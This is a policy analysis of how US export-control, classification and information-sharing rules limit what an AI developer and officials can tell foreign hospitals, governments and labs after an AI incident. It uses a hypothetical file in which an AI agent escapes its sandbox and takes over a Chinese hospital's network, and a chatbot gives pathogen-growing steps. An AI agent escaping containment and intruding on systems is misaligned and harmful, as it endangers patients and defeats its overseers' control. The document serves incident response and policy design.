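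The rule doesn't cover discreet sharing. A mailing list for vetted defenders limits who may read and forward a message, so whatever the developer posts there stays subject to the EAR. Under the EAR alone, a developer could lawfully post a chatbot's instructions for growing a listed pathogen on its website, but would need a licence to email them to Indonesia's health ministry. No responsible company would publish such instructions, but emailing them to the ministry might help.

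A manuscript also counts as published when its author sends it to journal editors, reviewers or conference organisers and intends it to appear if they accept it. Fouchier's submission to *Science*, which the Dutch government treated as an export, would probably have needed no licence under this wording. The section's examples do not include an advance copy for a hospital, and although the list is not exhaustive, a lawyer would hesitate to read it as covering one.

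Some published material stays controlled. Encryption software remains under the EAR unless its source code meets extra conditions, and an attack tool that encrypts its own traffic could count as encryption software. Under the separate and stricter arms regulations, the State Department has long held that a company needs permission before it puts military technical data online.

### What do the two cybersecurity exclusions cover?

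The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first tried to add the 2013 Wassenaar controls on intrusion software to US rules in May 2015, when the controls had no exemption for repair work. It received almost 300 comments. According to its *Information Security Controls* (2021), many commenters warned that controlling the technology for developing intrusion software could cripple legitimate research. BIS dropped the draft while the United States renegotiated the text abroad. The revised controls took effect on 7 March 2022, and BIS finalized the wording that May. American companies therefore never had to work under the version without exemptions, unlike companies in Japan.

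The exemptions depend on two definitions, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets out in its FAQs. "Vulnerability disclosure" means identifying, reporting or communicating a flaw to people "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation", or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. "Cyber incident response" means exchanging "necessary information on a cybersecurity incident" with people who have the same responsibility, in order to address the incident. BIS's examples include network administrators, national response teams, software developers and standards organisations.

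When both the recipient and the purpose fit, the technology in 4E001.a and 4E001.c becomes EAR99, and the developer can send it without filing a form or waiting for approval. BIS can still ask afterwards what the company sent and why, so the engineers should keep a record of each recipient and the repair each message was for.

The exclusions apply to no other entries. They do not cover software or equipment for delivering intrusion software (4D004 and 4A005), and the entries for pathogens and advanced chips have no equivalent exclusions. A developer whose chatbot has helped someone grow a listed pathogen has no exemption for sending a foreign government a detailed warning, even though that warning may be more urgent than one about intrusion software.

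BIS has left some doubt about whether the exclusion covers Chinese government recipients. Its 2021 rule applies the exclusion "regardless of the type of end user", but BIS says in its FAQs that exports to government end users in the country groups that include China need a licence even for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. The better reading, which a note in the regulations supports, is that the FAQ answer concerns only items still on the control list. An explanation that meets the exclusion is no longer on that list, so the two statements are consistent.

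Another answer is harder to reconcile. BIS considers a hypothetical American professional who trains a partner company's defenders in a country from one of those groups, with a few of that country's officials in the room. It concludes that he needs a licence, without separating what he explains from the software he hands over. A company lawyer who reads that answer during an urgent incident may tell the engineers to wait until government officials have left the call before sharing details.

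CNCERT, China's national response team for network emergencies, fits BIS's examples well because it coordinates repairs. A diplomat on the incident channel is a poor fit, although the developer could argue that a ministry that relays alerts to hospitals is coordinating the response.

Commenters also asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to extend the exclusion to information that is not strictly necessary and to sharing that prevents future incidents. BIS declined in 2022 because it thought the control did not apply to much of what they described. This limit matters for a Chinese laboratory that wants to learn from the containment failure (item 6). The exclusion probably covers the laboratory's engineers if they run the same sandbox product, because they have the same flaw to repair. If they run a different product, their interest is research, which the exclusion may not cover.

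### What does Licence Exception ACE add?

Suppose the agent also wrote a separate program that sends the exploit to one machine after another. BIS treats an exploit as unlisted even if it can also command other attack software, but a program made only to deliver exploits falls under 4D004. The hospital's engineers may want a copy of this program so they can recognise it. The exclusions cover technology but not software, so the developer has to rely on a licence exception that BIS created in 2021.

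eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* permits the export of the listed cybersecurity items to most of the world without an application. It does not apply to a few embargoed countries, and it has two further limits for countries such as China. It bars most exports to "government end users" there, even in an emergency. It allows exports to other recipients there only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response, unless the recipient belongs to a favoured class or the release is a deemed export.

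The favoured class contains banks, insurers, civil health and medical institutions, and subsidiaries of US companies. Institutions in this class do not count as government end users, so a civilian Chinese hospital, like the one in the incident file, qualifies even if the state owns it. A utility, such as a Chinese electricity company, counts as a government end user if a government controls 25 per cent or more of its voting shares or can appoint most of its board.

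| Recipient | Software that delivers the exploit | Explanation of the escape, for a repair | The same explanation, for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian hospital in China | ACE | Exclusion | ACE |
| Private Chinese company that the agent attacked | ACE, for the response only | Exclusion | Licence |
| Chinese ministry or state-controlled utility | Licence | Exclusion, with the doubt about BIS's FAQs | Licence |
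| Chinese engineer on the developer's US staff | ACE | Exclusion | ACE |
| UK AI Security Institute | ACE | Exclusion | ACE |

The deemed-export rule leaves open whether an engineer from China can study the sandbox escape. The last two rows show that she normally can under ACE, unless she acts for the Chinese government. The British institute can try the same escape on other companies' models. No one can use ACE if they know, or have reason to know, that the recipient will use the item against a computer system without its owner's permission.

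BIS lets national response teams in Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan receive cybersecurity items for incident response despite its limits on exports to governments, but it makes no such allowance for China's team.

DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021), a law firm's analysis, calls ACE "highly fact-specific" and useful only for a narrow subset of exports. That understates its usefulness after a breach at a hospital, but using ACE does take work, because the developer has to find out who owns each victim. One company complained that it would have to check researchers' government ties before speaking to them. BIS agreed that exporters would sometimes have to do this, but kept the rule because those governments could otherwise obtain the items through people acting on their behalf.

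An engineer can also carry listed tools to the hospital on her laptop under another BIS exception, which covers "tools of trade" on temporary trips to any country outside the most heavily embargoed group. The export paperwork would probably take less time than getting a visa.

### Can the US government pass the file on?

Officials who email the developer's findings to Beijing are exporting them too. Under eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Licence Exception GOV covers exports that a US agency makes for its own official use, or to carry out a programme with foreign governments that is "authorized by law and subject to control by the President by other means". It is uncertain whether the incident channel is such a programme, because the public record of it is a fact sheet and some speeches. Government lawyers could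 rely on the president's authority over diplomacy, and BIS would probably not act against officials who sent an alert with White House approval.

The exception does not apply when the agency is only a "transmittal agent" for a private person. If CAISI forwards the developer's email unchanged as a favour, the developer probably remains the exporter and needs whatever licence the contents require. If officials choose which facts to include and send them as a US government alert, the exception is much more likely to apply. Preparing the alert takes hours, and officials may add secrets to it.

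A company can also send items directly on the government's behalf. The international arrangement must already be in operation, the company must have a contract with an agency to supply the items, and the head of the responsible agency or a designee must authorise the export in writing, naming the items and recipients. An agency could put most of this in place before any accident, but none has announced such an arrangement for the incident channel. The clause also excludes items controlled for chemical or biological weapons reasons, so a company could not use it to send pathogen technology.

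One part of License Exception GOV permits many exports to agencies of allied governments for official use. These "cooperating governments" do not include China. Since March 2022, this part of GOV has excluded cybersecurity items, but License Exception ACE covers those items for Australia and Britain.

One clause of GOV goes further than the provisions above. It authorises the release of controlled technology to international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, including what they see at an American site and what Americans tell them orally. The clause sets no general nationality test, so it can cover inspectors from rival states. The United States has therefore already accepted that foreign inspectors may learn controlled information when a treaty depends on it. No treaty on AI gives anyone a comparable role.

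Section 126.4 of the arms regulations (ITAR) contains a similar exemption for transfers by or for US agencies. The arms embargo on China disables most ITAR exemptions and leaves only parts of this one usable. In practice, an account of an escaped military AI agent could reach Beijing only if the US government chose to share it.

### How fast is an emergency licence?

Applicants may ask the exporter services office of the Bureau of Industry and Security for emergency processing, but this does not guarantee a fast answer. They must still write a full application, which other departments may review.

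A few days seems a reasonable guess for processing an emergency application that every agency supports, though BIS publishes no figure. Applying matters most if a company on the Entity List makes the remote-access program.

BIS can also issue a general permission that covers many exporters at once. Within days of listing Huawei in May 2019, it published a temporary licence that allowed companies to report security flaws to Huawei. When that licence ended in August 2020, BIS kept a narrow standing permission for security research needed to keep existing Huawei networks reliable. This is good evidence that BIS can write an exemption for repairs quickly. But it wrote that one because American rural telephone companies ran on Huawei equipment, and most other listed Chinese firms have no such permission.

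### Can officials show a secret to a foreigner to save lives?

Section 4.2(b) of Executive Order 13526, the Obama administration's classification order, lets an agency head or designee disclose classified information in an emergency to people who are not otherwise eligible to see it. The disclosure must be necessary to respond to "an imminent threat to life" or to defend the homeland. This applies even to documents that normally can't be shared without the originating agency's consent. Officials must tell that agency about the disclosure promptly, and the implementing rules set a target of 72 hours.

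The same rules require officials to disclose as little as possible to as few people as possible, brief the recipients, and have them sign nondisclosure agreements. A federal representative should keep the documents in all but the most extraordinary cases. The disclosed information stays classified.

The clause doesn't require either the recipients or the people in danger to be American. An official could plausibly use it to tell the head of the Chinese hospital's network team which other machines the agent controls, if patients' lives depend on those machines. Using it to warn a Chinese ministry would be much harder to defend, because a separate provision of the order covers releases to foreign governments. The emergency rules also assume that the recipient is an individual who will sign a secrecy promise to the US government and keep it. A Chinese official could hardly make that promise,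 since his job would be to report what he had learned. The clause does not cover Restricted Data.

American intelligence agencies have a more practical precedent for warning rivals. Intelligence Community Directive 191, from 2015, requires them to warn intended victims, including foreigners, when they learn of an impending killing, serious bodily injury or kidnapping. In March 2024 the United States told Russia that extremists were planning to attack a large gathering in Moscow. About two weeks later, gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall there. The White House said it had shared the information under this policy.

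The duty does not fit an AI accident exactly, because nobody intends to hurt the hospital's patients. The Russian case still shows that officials can remove the sources from a secret warning and deliver it to a hostile government. But such a warning may contain little, and Russian officials complained that the one they received lacked detail.

### Does the 2015 information-sharing law override export control?

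The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that tell each other, or the US government, about cyber threats. It has the broadest wording of any rule considered here, allowing a company to share "cyber threat indicators" for a cybersecurity purpose "notwithstanding any other provision of law". The indicators include information needed to describe a security flaw, a way of exploiting it or the harm an incident caused, which would cover items 2 and 3 and much of the logs. The company must first remove personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat.

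The override does not cover warnings to a "foreign power", which the Act excludes from its definition of a permitted recipient. The term comes from US surveillance law and covers foreign governments and the organisations that they openly direct and control. The exclusion therefore applies to the Chinese ministries and the Australian government, and may apply to a state-run Chinese hospital. It does not forbid the developer to write to them, but the ordinary export rules apply.

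Read literally, the Act lets the developer describe the flaw to a private foreign company, even a Chinese software maker on the Entity List. No court appears to have decided whether Congress meant to override export controls in this way, and a judge might well doubt that it would have done so without mentioning them. Because civil liability under the EAR is strict, few companies would want to be the first to test the question in court.

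The Act may do more for the developer at home. *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*, a note from the law firm Hunton, mentions safeguards on how regulators use what companies share. These could ease the fear that reporting promptly to Washington will lead to a letter like Anthropic's, although nobody knows whether they would stop Commerce from acting on national security grounds. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that sharing under the Act is voluntary.

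In early December 2026 the Act was in force but due to expire on 11 December. Its original ten-year term ended in September 2025. Congress revived it until 30 January 2026 and then let it lapse again, according to Hunton and to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). A spending law signed on 3 February extended it to the end of September. The law firm note *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* reports that this extension applied retroactively from the first expiry. The current extension comes from a stopgap funding law that Trump signed in early September, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026).

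In November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections to 2035 through the annual defence bill. Federal News Network names Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee and has free-speech concerns, as the main obstacle. Industry groups have told Congress that Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearinghouse through which companies and agencies find and patch software flaws, depends on the Act. During a lapse, a lawyer could tell a developer only that another retroactive renewal was possible, not guaranteed.

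### What does nuclear law allow in an emergency?

The Energy Department's rules on helping foreign nuclear programmes contain the clearest emergency exception in neighbouring US law. An American engineer normally needs the department's specific authorisation to help a reactor in a country such as China. But section 810.6 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations gives standing permission for help that prevents or corrects a current or imminent radiological emergency at a safeguarded nuclear facility, one that international inspectors monitor. The emergency must seriously endanger people outside the plant, and the department must judge that it cannot be dealt with by other means. The helper must notify the department in writing beforehand and may go ahead if the department does not object within 48 hours.

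Under this clause, silence from officials counts as consent, while an emergency application to BIS requires explicit approval. The clause covers assistance as well as documents.

These conditions would be hard to reproduce for AI. The clause covers only safeguarded facilities, which inspectors already know, and no international body inspects AI laboratories. China, as a nuclear-weapon state, opens only selected facilities to inspectors, so the clause may not cover most Chinese reactors either. Forty-eight hours is also a long time for a hospital to wait for a warning. There is no well-known case of anyone using the clause, so it is better evidence of what the US government will put in a regulation than of how such a rule works in an emergency.

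### The incident file from the first hour to the first month

The following time estimates assume that the developer has export lawyers on call, that the hospital is civilian, that neither the hospital nor the software maker is on the Entity List, and that the Commerce Department sends no letter.

In the first hour, the developer calls the hospital, tells it that an AI agent is in its network and gives it the addresses and file names found so far. The developer sends the same message to CNCERT, to US officials and, if the agent has reached Australia, to the Australian government. The developer needs no permission for any of this. An alert through the incident channel will probably reach Beijing later than the developer's own message, perhaps the next day, because officials first have to agree on the text.

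On the first day, the developer reports the flaw to the program's maker and the hospital as vulnerability disclosure. It searches the logs for commands that involved the hospital's machines and sends those extracts. It also publishes the traces so that hospitals it doesn't know about can check their own systems. US officials can share the intelligence assessment with Australia, and others start work on a version that could be shared with Beijing.

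**The first week.** Reviewers clear most of the remaining logs for release, and the hospital receives an account of how the agent got out. If a patient's life depends on identifying the ten networks listed only in the intelligence assessment, the decision on sharing that list should take hours. Without a clear threat to life, it could easily take the whole week. A developer that needs a licence, for example because the logs contain chip designs, should have applied by now but should not expect an answer this week.

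In the first month, once the maker has issued a fix and users have had time to install it, the developer can publish the flaw and a technical account of the escape. After publication, the EAR no longer restrict sharing that account with a Chinese laboratory, a ministry or a company on the Entity List. A complete account will probably take longer than a month, since OpenAI needed 37 days to publish its report on the Hugging Face attack.

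| Item | To the Australian government | To Beijing | To the Chinese hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fact, time and place | First hour; not technology | First hour from the developer, about a day through the channel; not technology | First hour; not technology |
| 2. Addresses and traces | First hour; mostly not technology, then published | Same | Same |
| 3. Unpatched flaw | First day, to the national response team; exclusion | First day, to CNCERT; exclusion, with some doubt about government recipients | First day; exclusion |
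| 4. Exploit code | First week, if defenders need it; EAR99 | Lawful for most civilian bodies as EAR99, but the developer will probably wait for the fix | First week, if needed to test the repair; EAR99 |
| 5. Logs and transcripts | Extracts in a day, most of the rest in a week; ACE or GOV for many listed parts | Extracts in a day; listed parts need a licence or a US government export under GOV, unless the exclusion covers them | Extracts in a day, most of the rest in a week; exclusion or ACE for the cyber parts, a licence for unrelated listed technology |
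| 6. Training and containment failure | First week; ACE for the details of the escape | General account in a week; details after a month by publication, or earlier under GOV | First week; exclusion or ACE |
| 7. The model itself | No licence today, but only if the developer agrees; a month or more | Probably no licence for a civilian laboratory, but the developer is unlikely to agree | Not needed |
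| 8. Intelligence assessment | First day; a disclosure officer's decision | About a week for a version without sources; a senior official's decision | Through the version for Beijing, or within hours under section 4.2(b) if lives are at risk, which would be an untested use |

If the maker of the remote-access program is on the Entity List, only item 3 changes much, but the other hospitals depend on that item. After giving a bare warning on the first day, the developer has to either wait for an emergency licence or publish the details before a fix exists. If the maker is privately owned, the developer could also rely on the 2015 Act. No court has tested that argument, and it might expire on 11 December.

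## What legal changes have been proposed for emergency sharing, and would they work?

Existing exceptions let the developer in the incident file tell the hospital nearly everything it needs, but a few other disclosures still face legal barriers. The developer needs a licence to describe the flaw to a software maker on the Entity List, to send a foreign health ministry the steps that a chatbot gave someone for growing a listed pathogen, or to explain a sandbox escape to a Chinese laboratory that only wants to learn from it. US officials have no quick way to tell Beijing about the ten networks that appear only in the intelligence assessment. Researchers and companies have proposed remedies for some of these problems, mainly for biosecurity testing, but nobody appears to have published a draft export-control exception for AI incidents.

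### How would the incident channel handle these laws?

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has published the most detailed plans for a US–China channel. Its paper *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Elmgren and Koh, defines an AI incident as a discrete event that endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". Several failed clinical systems at one hospital may not require a large-scale response, so the break-in might qualify only once the developer had traced the agent to other networks.

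One proposal is for civilian agencies to use an emergency channel routinely, because older lines have failed in crises. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after the mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001. Calls on the two militaries' telephone link require 48 hours' notice.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue modelled on the regular US–China talks about safety at sea. The two countries would use it to agree on definitions, share information routinely, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Its subgroups would include technical officials and people from industry.

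Neither Elmgren and Koh's preview of their research nor the published summary of Elmgren's report with Godek mentions export control or classification. This matters little for a first alert, which would mostly contain nothing controlled or classified, but it matters more for the later reviews, which would need the logs and the account of the containment failure (items 5 and 6). If the subgroup included an engineer from Zhipu AI, which is on the Entity List, an American company's engineer would need a licence to explain even technology that is not on the Commerce Control List to them.

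Elmgren and Koh want both governments to recognise the channel formally. This would make it easier to argue that the channel is a programme "authorized by law" for the purposes of Licence Exception GOV, because it would then rest on more than a fact sheet.

They also borrow the Frontier Model Forum's (2026) distinction between information sharing, which is usually continuous and based on relationships, and incident reporting, which is a formal notice to a designated authority that a qualifying incident has occurred. An exception limited to formal notices would be easy to police, since each notice has a date, a sender and a recipient. But it would not cover the phone calls in which engineers share much of the useful detail.

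### What would an exception for AI incidents have to cover?

BIS could start from its cyber incident response exclusion, which works quickly because the sender decides whether it applies and files nothing.

Extending the same wording to pathogens (1E001) would let a developer send a health ministry the steps its chatbot wrote. This would be a much larger concession than the cyber one, because a software flaw loses most of its value to attackers once users install a fix, while a method for growing a pathogen stays dangerous indefinitely. The ministry may also not need the full method, since it mainly wants to know whether the instructions would have worked. BIS could reasonably require a licence for the steps themselves while promising a quick decision.

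Widening the list of recipients would help the Chinese laboratory that wants to learn from the sandbox escape. In 2022, BIS refused to cover sharing that prevents future incidents. That refusal is easier to defend for AI than for ordinary software, because almost any AI laboratory could say that it wanted to prevent an accident. If the exclusion covered prevention, it would no longer separate repairs from research.

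An ordinary licence exception would not let exporters share incident details with a software maker on the Entity List, because exporters cannot use licence exceptions for listed companies except in narrow cases. BIS would have to write the permission into the Entity List rules or remove the information from the EAR, and it has done both for technical standards.

### How quickly can BIS write a carve-out?

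When BIS put Huawei on the Entity List on 16 May 2019, Huawei's engineers were working with American engineers on the committees that write technical standards, including those for 5G mobile networks. After the listing, an American who explained unlisted technology in such a meeting could need a licence. Six days later, BIS issued a temporary licence that let American companies continue the 5G work. It settled the matter in a 2024 rule, which also describes what happened in between.

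In June 2020, shortly before the temporary licence ran out, BIS issued a lasting permission for limited releases of low-level technology to Huawei in standards organisations. The permission did not cover other listed companies, and American firms stopped sharing data in meetings that those companies attended. Participants often did not know who the others worked for. Standards bodies also began to see the United States as a poor place to meet.

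BIS extended the permission to other companies on the Entity List in September 2022, but only where the licence requirement came solely from the list's main provision. It had already listed many organisations under other provisions, and it listed more than 400 that way between June 2020 and July 2024. In July 2024 it moved the permission into the part of the EAR that defines the regulations' scope. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department, BIS Issues New Rule To Help Safeguard U.S. Role* (2024) explains that a qualifying release is now outside the EAR if the participants intend to publish the standard.

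BIS took six days to issue a temporary fix, thirteen months to issue a rule about one company, and five years to issue a rule that worked generally. The evidence that the earlier versions kept people from speaking comes largely from companies that wanted a wider exemption, and BIS does not say how many withdrew. Still, BIS concluded that losing American influence over standards was a greater threat than releasing low-level technology to listed companies, and an agency seldom admits that its own controls have harmed national security.

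The 2022 permission covered mainly unlisted (EAR99) items, plus some cryptography. A description of a flaw, sent for repair, is also EAR99, so an equally broad permission for flaw reports would let the developer in the incident file send item 3 at once to a software maker on the Entity List. BIS could justify it in the same way, since American hospitals may run the same program. But standards are eventually published, while a flaw has to stay private until the fix is ready, so BIS could not rely on publication as a safeguard and would probably want a record of each message instead.

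The standards rule may already help a little with item 6. Suppose an international committee is writing a public standard for containing AI agents, and engineers from a listed Chinese laboratory attend. An American developer could discuss the unlisted parts of its accident there, provided it did so to develop the standard. It still could not share the detailed method of the sandbox escape if that method falls under 4E001.c.

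Other recent rules suggest that BIS's speed depends more on political will than on how hard a rule is to draft. BIS suspended its ownership rule for the Entity List nine days after the White House announced a trade deal with China (International Trade Insights, 2025) and set the rule to return on 10 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). In contrast, BIS took eighteen months to carry out the promised rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule. It sent a final rule on the subject for White House review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026).

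Even six days would be too slow during a break-in. A carve-out would have to be added to the regulations before an incident, when there is little political urgency to add it.

### Would faster permission for testers help?

The fullest proposal for people who test models for dangerous biological knowledge comes from export lawyers. Bloomfield and colleagues want BIS and the State Department to first issue guidance that explains which licences suit this work and confirms that an American who tests a model in good faith is not illegally assisting a weapons programme. The guidance would also guarantee response times for urgent applications, though they do not suggest a number of days.

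They also propose an EAR licence exception and a matching ITAR exemption, under which approved organisations could share test material with foreign specialists without applying each time. The conditions might include:

- specialists from specified low-risk countries only
- biosecurity procedures and staff screening at the organisation
- records that the government can inspect
- periodic audits

These safeguards are stronger than those of the cyber exclusion. The proposal would solve the problem of the small testing firm whose only anthrax specialists are European, if the firm had obtained approval before the accident. It also covers repairing a model's safeguards, so a transcript from a real incident might qualify when specialists use it for that. It would not let the developer send the transcript to the Indonesian health ministry, which isn't doing any testing. It also would not help a Chinese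 specialist, because China would almost certainly not count as low-risk.

Bloomfield and colleagues ask BIS and the State Department to deal with chemical, radiological and nuclear testing at the same time. For nuclear weapons, the proposal would also need the Energy Department and perhaps Congress, because neither agency can lift the Atomic Energy Act's restrictions on Restricted Data.

Guidance alone would be the easiest of these changes to make. BIS could publish an FAQ stating that a break-in by an AI agent counts as a cybersecurity incident, and that engineers may explain the flaw to a government response team such as CNCERT. Both points follow from the better reading of the existing rules, but a lawyer who has to decide quickly during an emergency would rather have a direct statement from BIS than an argument based on reading two of its documents together.

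### Could officials approve messages in advance?

After the September agreement, the IAPS memo *Operationalizing U.S.-China AI Incident Notification* recommended that the two sides use a standard text template for serious incidents. It also covers who should receive alerts and gives examples of when to send one. Elmgren and Koh suggest building a template from existing work, including the OECD's reporting framework.

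A template could also help legally. Lawyers could agree beforehand that certain fields, such as the time of the incident, the type of system affected and an engineer's phone number, contain neither controlled technology nor secrets. BIS aims to issue advisory opinions within 30 days, which is slow in an emergency but fast enough for reviewing a form in advance. The gain would be modest, because the safe fields are mostly items 1 and 2, which the developer can already send. The difficult material would end up in the field for the cause.

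Secret information can be shared only if someone with the authority to release it approves. Elmgren and Koh propose modeling the American office on the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which has a State Department official as director and a senior military officer as deputy. In the AI version, CAISI would supply the deputy. They do not propose giving the office authority to release other agencies' secrets, and no published proposal seems to.

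The president could issue a directive giving the office advance permission to tell Beijing which networks an agent has reached, without revealing the source, and requiring it to report each release to the intelligence agencies afterwards, much as the emergency clause in the classification order already does. That would cut the wait for the ten missing networks from about a week to hours. The intelligence agencies would have good reason to object that naming ten infected networks, however carefully the message is worded, shows Chinese officials that someone outside can see those networks. Advance permission would not remove that risk, and an official with one hour to decide may misjudge it.

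Any such authority should belong to a permanent office. Asia Society notes that the State Department special envoy who helped lead the American side in Geneva held a post that did not continue under the next administration.

The office would also need to receive the facts of an incident. In 2024, when BIS proposed that developers of advanced models report to it quarterly, IAPS asked that BIS also be able to request reports between deadlines and pass safety-critical information to other bodies. This recommendation addresses incident reporting from developers to government, which is also weak, but it does not specifically mention foreign governments.

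### Would a binding agreement solve the Chinese side?

China's Data Security Law lets the authorities answer foreign requests for data under treaties and agreements that China has joined, so a binding AI agreement would give them a legal basis for doing so. The agreement could also name the ministry that approves transfers and set it a deadline, neither of which Article 36 of the law does. If a Chinese developer's agent were out of control in an American hospital's systems, the developer would then know which ministry to ask for approval before giving its logs to the FBI.

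An agreement could help in the United States too. BIS already lets inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention see controlled technology, and it could write a similar clause for named officials under an AI agreement. The agreement could be an executive agreement, which does not need Senate approval, like the one the United States and the Soviet Union used to set up their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in 1987.

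But analysts who have studied the channel closely mostly want to keep it free of legal obligations. Elmgren and Koh propose a voluntary arrangement without enforceable commitments. They expect American officials to worry that China will demand concessions for taking part, and think the best safeguard is for both governments to see the channel as useful to themselves. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, say the dialogue should not aim at a binding treaty, though they would welcome a commitment to make contact outside scheduled meetings when something urgent happens. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, writes in ChinaTalk that treaties are unlikely in the near term. He cites the 2015 pledge by both governments not to support commercial cyber theft, which depended on proving intent when neither side trusted the other to judge it.

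The political argument for a voluntary channel is probably right, but such a channel would give a Chinese company no firmer legal basis for sending its records than it has now. The remaining legal basis is reciprocity, which Chinese officials can apply case by case. They would be more likely to do so if Washington had already sent something useful.

Brookings and Kimmel also want to keep export controls out of the talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who favours tighter controls, agrees, and thinks that even tighter controls would not rule out cooperation on safety. The United States can change its export rules without China's consent, so a carve-out for incident reports does not have to wait for the talks or become a concession in them.

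### What can rivals safely tell each other?

The most serious objection to easier sharing is that safety knowledge can make a rival's systems more capable. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives several examples. A test of how well a model attacks computer networks can also be used to train it to attack them. Research into what happens inside a model has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. Better control over AI systems could also encourage the Chinese armed forces to use them where they would otherwise consider it too risky.

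RAND compares this with the locks that prevent unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons. The United States shared that technology with the Soviet Union but not with Pakistan, partly because officials feared that Pakistan would then keep its weapons at higher readiness.

This worry applies well to an account of why an agent escaped. The hospital needs the account to judge whether the agent will return, but a Chinese laboratory could use it to run stronger agents with less fear of losing control of them. Chinese researchers would probably discover much of it themselves, but RAND argues that a lead of even a few months could matter if progress speeds up. That argument is harder to apply to item 3. A flaw in a remote-access program reveals almost nothing about how to build AI, and hiding it from the program's maker leaves American users exposed too.

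RAND considers incident reporting, meaning lessons about how reporting systems work, a safer subject for cooperation than technical safety methods. It notes that all three Chinese AI regulations then in force required some form of reporting. This argument supports agreeing on definitions and templates more strongly than it supports sending raw logs.

Logs can also reveal how capable a country's models are. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs*, a guide for unofficial talks between private experts, calls this "unintended capabilities disclosure" and treats it separately from spreading knowledge of how to build dangerous systems. The transcript in the incident file would show Chinese readers how long the agent took to find an unknown flaw. They could learn part of that from the hospital's own records, though, because the break-in already revealed that the agent can find such a flaw.

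According to the IAPS guide, some subjects are unlikely to cause either harm. They include possible routes to catastrophic accidents, ways to detect an AI system behaving abnormally, and technical details of tests for abilities that could help a system evade oversight. The last is close to item 6. But the law sorts topics by control-list entry rather than by danger, so a conversation that IAPS considers safe could still involve technology that needs a licence. Private experts also cannot use the exception for government exports.

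Kimmel asked 13 people to rate 12 topics for an official dialogue. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six worked in unofficial talks or AI safety. The former officials thought only nuclear risk and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software had a better than even chance of progress. When value was counted as well as feasibility, the whole group's top topics were chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, biosecurity controls on models, the risks from non-state actors, and nuclear risk.

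The sample is tiny and comes from Kimmel's own contacts and their referrals. The result still poses a legal problem, because the subjects where these experts see the most common ground include the two that US law restricts most tightly, pathogens and nuclear weapons. The governments could discuss threats and policies on those subjects but exchange very few examples. Open-source software is easier, because published programs and flaws reported for repair raise few export problems.

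### Would people abuse an emergency exception?

A rival could fake an emergency to obtain technology. The risk depends on who can trigger the exception. If a request from a Chinese ministry were enough, the ministry would be tempted to invent an emergency. Under the cyber exclusion, the sender decides, and in the incident file the developer knows from its own logs that its agent is in the hospital's systems.

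Real accidents may be the greater risk. In the Loral case, the rocket had crashed and the insurers needed an explanation, but the reviewers also advised China on where to look and how to test. An exemption limited to information "necessary" for the repair guards against some of this, but that limit is hard to keep to in a long technical conversation, because an engineer who wants to help will naturally keep answering questions.

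Enforcement would also become harder, because any company caught sending controlled technology could claim it was responding to an incident. Records and audits like those Bloomfield and colleagues suggest would solve much of that problem. Requiring companies to notify BIS within, say, three days of sending anything would help further, but developers remember Anthropic's letter. If notifying BIS can lead to a worldwide ban on the model, some developers will withhold the warning to avoid filing the notice. BIS could reduce that fear by promising not to use a notice as the sole basis for a letter, though officials facing a dangerous model would be reluctant to bind themselves.

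A new exception may not be needed, since the developer can already send the hospital a lot on the first day. The table lists the cases where one might still be needed.

| Stuck case | What would free it | Closest published proposal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw, to a listed software maker | Permission to send unlisted repair information to Entity List companies | None known; the 2022 standards rule is a precedent | No publication to act as a safeguard |
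| Pathogen steps, to a foreign ministry | An incident exclusion for 1E001, or a guaranteed quick decision | Bloomfield and colleagues, for testers in low-risk countries | The method stays dangerous |
| Sandbox escape, to a Chinese laboratory | A wider cyber exclusion | Companies' request, which BIS declined in 2022 | Hard to separate repair from research |
| Remote access to the model after a Commerce letter | An exemption for incident responders in the letter | None known | The letter exists to stop access |
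| Intelligence on ten Chinese networks | Advance release authority for a named office | None known; Elmgren and Koh exclude intelligence | Reveals American access |
| Chinese developer's logs, to the FBI | A binding agreement with a named authority and deadline | None known; Elmgren and Koh prefer a voluntary channel | Little political support |

The first case has the best ratio of benefit to risk because the information is unlisted, the recipient is the only company that can repair the program, and BIS has written something similar before. For the sandbox escape and the ten networks, the existing law reflects a real conflict of interests that a faster procedure would not remove.

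### Which pending measures bear on this?

Congress is considering tighter controls. IAPS wants the Remote Access Security Act to close the gap for rented chips and has published a brief on how to scope the bill. Depending on its final wording, the bill might give BIS firmer grounds for requiring a licence when Chinese investigators question a model over the internet after an accident. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026 responds to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Agent transcripts are also model answers, so the bill's definition of theft matters to a developer that expects to send thousands of pages of them abroad.

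Bessent told CNBC in September that the US and China would discuss protocols and try to agree on the leading dangers, including "uncontrollable agents", according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*.

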